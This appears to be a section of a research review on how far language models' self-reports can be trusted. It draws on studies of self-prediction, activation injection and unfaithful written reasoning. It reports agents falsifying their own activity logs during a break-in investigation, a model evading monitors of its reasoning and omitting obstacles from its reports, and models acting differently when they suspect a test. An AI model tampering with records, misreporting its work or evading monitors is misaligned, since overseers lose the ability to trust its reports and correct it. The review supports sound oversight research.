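The best evidence for self-knowledge without special training comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a model had to name a particular word of its reply, such as the fourth, before writing the reply. In another, it had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would take once it had reasoned at length. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

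One of their experiments suggests how this may work. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with particular words, without ever asking it about itself. Afterwards it could answer "What will my first word likely be?" The model may simply have started to produce its reply and reported the first word. An outsider can't do that, so the model has an advantage, but this method doesn't require any information about how the word was chosen.

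Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked about internal states instead of replies in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used standard interpretability tools to collect facts about Llama-3.1-8B, such as what kind of text activates a particular feature, and trained several models to state those facts. To ask about a feature, they inserted its direction into the explaining model's input, much as an activation decoder receives activations. The table shows scores out of 100 on features and activations not in the training data. The first score measures how closely a description matched the reference label, and the second measures how well it predicted which text would activate the direction.

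| Source of the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model under study | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own activations much better than a larger model in its family or an unrelated model of the same size did. It needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the similar-feature method. But its most closely related models explained its activations about as well, probably because they use nearly the same coordinates. The 70-billion-parameter model's results support this explanation, since it scored only 12.6 on whole activations until the researchers gave it a pretrained map from the smaller model's coordinates to its own.

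Li and colleagues also acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. The model under study stayed fixed while training changed the explaining model, so the explaining model learned to describe an earlier version of itself. Geiping addresses this by taking the correct answers from the model's current state throughout training. A typical question asks which expert block in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer appears nowhere in the conversation, and with 256 experts, a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time.

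Geiping reports that models can learn several skills of this kind without losing general ability, and calls them proprioception, after the body's sense of its own position, to distinguish them from introspection. Anyone with the weights can check which expert was active, but there is no comparable record of why a model refused a request. Training a model to answer questions about facts like the active expert might therefore not improve its answers about its reasons.

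### Self-descriptions that fit other models as well

An operator usually wants to know what a model would do, for example whether it would lie under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of such behavior on nine evaluations, whose topics included bias, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying and policy violations by agents. They used nine models from six laboratories, including three frontier models that they ran both with and without reasoning.

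Each evaluation has many conditions, which in the sycophancy test are school or university subjects. For each subject, the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated how well its predictions correlated with the measurements. Crucially, they also asked it the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

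| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, with its record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
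| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, averaged, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The two questions worked about equally well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the noise. The 0.35 for other models may partly reflect averaging, which cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time, and these correlated on average 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

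If all models behaved alike, this result would be unsurprising, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. In the study, the share ranged from about 0.04 on a test of knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for different models, to about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow policy. The models' answers captured little of this share even on the policy tests, where it was large.

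When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions about itself contained a little information that other models' average behaviour did not (a partial correlation of 0.12). Some of that information may come from reading the questions more closely rather than from self-knowledge.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. An operator learns little about a model from the answer "I would never do that", and asking it about a generic agent is at least as informative and less biased.

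The frontier models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, though the confidence interval is too wide to rule out a small one. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models improved only at the kind of prediction they had practised. The training also changed how the models behaved, so what they learned was partly about their behaviour before training, as with the copies in Li and colleagues' study.

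These results are compatible with those of Naphade and colleagues, because the two groups asked about different things. A model produces its next reply through a single computation, and it can begin that computation to answer a question about the reply. No single run of the network represents a rate across hundreds of situations, so the model has to estimate it. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it seems to draw on a general theory, in this case about how AI assistants behave.

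### States that change behaviour but go unreported

The concept injection studies in the previous section found that some models can occasionally report a change to their activations. Ferrara tested this in August 2026 with stricter controls on eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, a program altered its internal state, for example by replacing part of the residual stream. The model then had to say whether anything had changed. For comparison, Ferrara included runs with no alteration and runs with random alterations.

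The largest test covered 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs in two models. The models' reports distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is effectively chance, but the activations did contain the information. A linear probe at the altered layer was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75% for Mistral-7B, and at two later layers it made no errors on 48 test cases. After Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report such alterations, it detected all 100 alterations in a test that used directions it had never encountered, with no false alarms in 100 normal runs.

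Qwen without this training answered "no change" on essentially every trial, and an answer that never varies gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the model has detected. Qwen's stated confidence did vary, and was lower after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). The prompt may also matter a great deal, as it did for the larger Qwen model in the previous section. Ferrara's null result is strong evidence about these small models under these prompts, but weaker evidence about what better questions or larger models could achieve.

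A second study, Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), used a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in several open models. This direction separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara added it to three models while they read and answered neutral tasks, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The options included pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, and nothing.

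The pain direction had a large effect on behaviour. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction. Yet it named pain in none of 2,880 trials, including those with a version of the model trained to stop denying feelings. A probe could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy from the activations just before the report.

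A model's report that something is wrong might come from the gloomy text of its own answer rather than from its internal state. To measure the effect of the text, Ferrara showed each model the altered answer again with the pain direction switched off. In the two smaller models, the internal state added almost nothing to the reports based on the text alone.

Keeping the direction switched on during the question made little difference at the usual strength, where no version of any model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of reports. But it also found pain in 38.3% of cases when asked about the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else, so the injection was probably biasing all its judgements. An unaltered model that read the strongly altered answers recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on the version, so having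 another model read the answers was often more useful than asking the model itself.

The word "pain" may be a poor label for the direction. In a separate check, the direction made Llama write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never words for physical pain. A model that didn't choose "pain" might therefore have rejected the word because it didn't fit. But a poor label doesn't explain why the model usually answered that nothing had changed, which was wrong whatever the direction is called. The experiment also gives no evidence that the models felt anything.

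Training can make self-reports accurate. Ferrara trained models on conversations whose text was the same whether or not the program had injected an emotion. The models then named the injected state correctly on every new task. But similar models, tested on directions absent from training, named the state at most 6% of the time and often answered "nothing". An operator who trains a model to report certain states therefore can't treat its failure to report other states as evidence that they are absent.

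### Written reasoning as a report

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the most widely used self-report, and monitors read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. One advantage over an explanation given afterwards is that the model may need the text to do the task, since it has to write out the steps of any calculation too long to complete internally.

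A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the hints swayed the models but were often missing from the written reasoning.

A self-report can also describe steps that never took place. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports further examples from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the prompt gave Claude a hard problem and a proposed solution to check. Claude's written reasoning justified an incorrect solution, while the traced circuit showed that it had worked backwards from the proposed one. When the prompt included no proposed solution, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but the circuit showed that it had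 guessed.

These were early reasoning experiments, and more capable models could be more open or less. The latest evidence from OpenAI is discouraging. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quotes at length, OpenAI reported that the new Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Both new models were also more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. The second finding may matter more to ordinary users, who rarely read the reasoning and rely on the final summary.

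In thezvi's view, OpenAI should expect such monitoring to have little value soon, at least where it matters most. For now, monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The quoted finding is narrower, covering some tests and one comparison between models. Anthropic had already seen a related problem in Claude Mythos Preview, where concealment features were active although the written reasoning left the model's intent unclear.

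Naphade and colleagues suggest that self-knowledge could make this worse, because a model that can foresee what it is about to write could steer away from an incriminating sentence before writing it. The ability that would make a model's honest reports more accurate might therefore also help it hide things.

### The Hugging Face transcripts

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face relied heavily on text that OpenAI's agents had written. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and a large collection of messages that the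 agents had sent one another.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agents had falsified entries in the record of what they did on the computers. All the changes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The written reasoning was still very informative. At least 20% of the agents wrote openly about wanting to tamper with their transcripts, and the investigators used the reasoning and the agents' messages to work out what the agents were planning. Wherever the agents gave a motive for tampering, it was to fool an automated scorer, not people. This stated motive may well be true, but it is a self-report, and the investigators had no independent way to check it.

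The investigators could not question the main model involved or replay the transcripts to recover its activations, because according to OpenAI the model was no longer available even to its own researchers. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a personal blog post, notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not occur in the investigators' report. Even with access to the model, reading its internal state would have been hard, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than an activation decoder can cover. The investigators would have needed probes that take little compute to pick out passages to decode.

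Because there was so much text, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so a misleading self-report can pass into a summary that looks independent.

### How much one report is worth

Suppose 1% of a model's conversations involve some unusual internal state, such as an injected concept. If the state is present, the model reports it 20% of the time, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 4.1 in the best concept-injection trials. If it is absent, assume that the model reports it anyway 1% of the time. In 10,000 conversations, the expected numbers are:

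| | Model reports the state | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State present | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| State absent | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Of the 119 reports, 20 are correct. A report therefore raises the probability that the state is present from 1% to about 17%:

(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.168

If the model doesn't report anything, the probability is 80/9,881, or about 0.8%, compared with 1% before the operator asked. The operator therefore learns almost nothing from silence, though a report is worth investigating.

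The value of a report depends heavily on the false positive rate. At a rate of 3%, which the tests of Opus 4.1 could not rule out, a report would raise the probability that the state is present to only 6%. At 0.1%, it would raise it to 67%. For a state that the models almost never reported, such as the injected pain, the absence of a report would leave the probability at 1%.

Asking a model again helps only if its errors vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of detection, five attempts would detect 67% of cases. But when the same bias produces every answer, consistency is a poor sign of accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave much the same predictions about themselves when asked repeatedly. In the pain study, Qwen2.5-32B answered "no change" in all 17,640 of its reports before it was trained not to deny feelings.

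A second kind of evidence helps much more. Suppose the operator also has a probe with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate, whose errors are independent of the model's. If the model reports the state and the probe also detects it, about 18 true cases and two false ones remain, so the probability rises to 90%. If the probe raises an alarm but the model does not report the state, the probability is 27%, compared with 31% for the probe alone. The model's denial is therefore not a good reason to ignore the alarm.

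### Evidence that would support a report

The independence in that calculation is easy to lose. If a developer uses the model's self-reports to label a probe's training data, the probe will learn to predict those reports, including the false ones. An activation decoder that starts as a copy of the model may make the same guesses. An unusual prompt can trigger both a self-report and an anomaly detector even though nobody has altered the internal state.

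The best check depends on what the model has reported.

| Report | Independent evidence | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| "The hint did not influence me" | The model's answers to similar questions without hints | Remove the hint and see whether the answer changes |
| "I carried the one" | A trace of the features active during the sum | Change the features for the last digit and see which digits of the answer change |
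| "Something is altering my thoughts" | A probe or anomaly detector tested on equally unusual prompts | Restore normal activations and see whether the report stops |
| "I ran the tests and they passed" | Logs that the agent cannot edit | Run the tests again |
| "I would never delete a user's files" | Measured behaviour of this model and close relatives | Create situations where deletion would be useful |

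Any customer of a closed model can check whether a hint mattered, because the check doesn't require access to activations. The result is often all a user needs, though finding out how the hint mattered requires access to the model's internal state.

Henry describes an intervention of this kind from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did not misbehave in any of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it stated that it suspected a test. To test whether this suspicion affected its behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions that might represent the suspicion, such as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

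The model stated its suspicion less often. It misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios in most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some directions. Random directions had neither effect. Changing the suspected internal state changed both what the model said and what it did, which supports the model's report in a way that further questions could not. The result also shows that the perfect score partly depended on the model recognising the test. However, Henry notes that even the altered model behaved no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios. Henry also notes that Anthropic believes recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.
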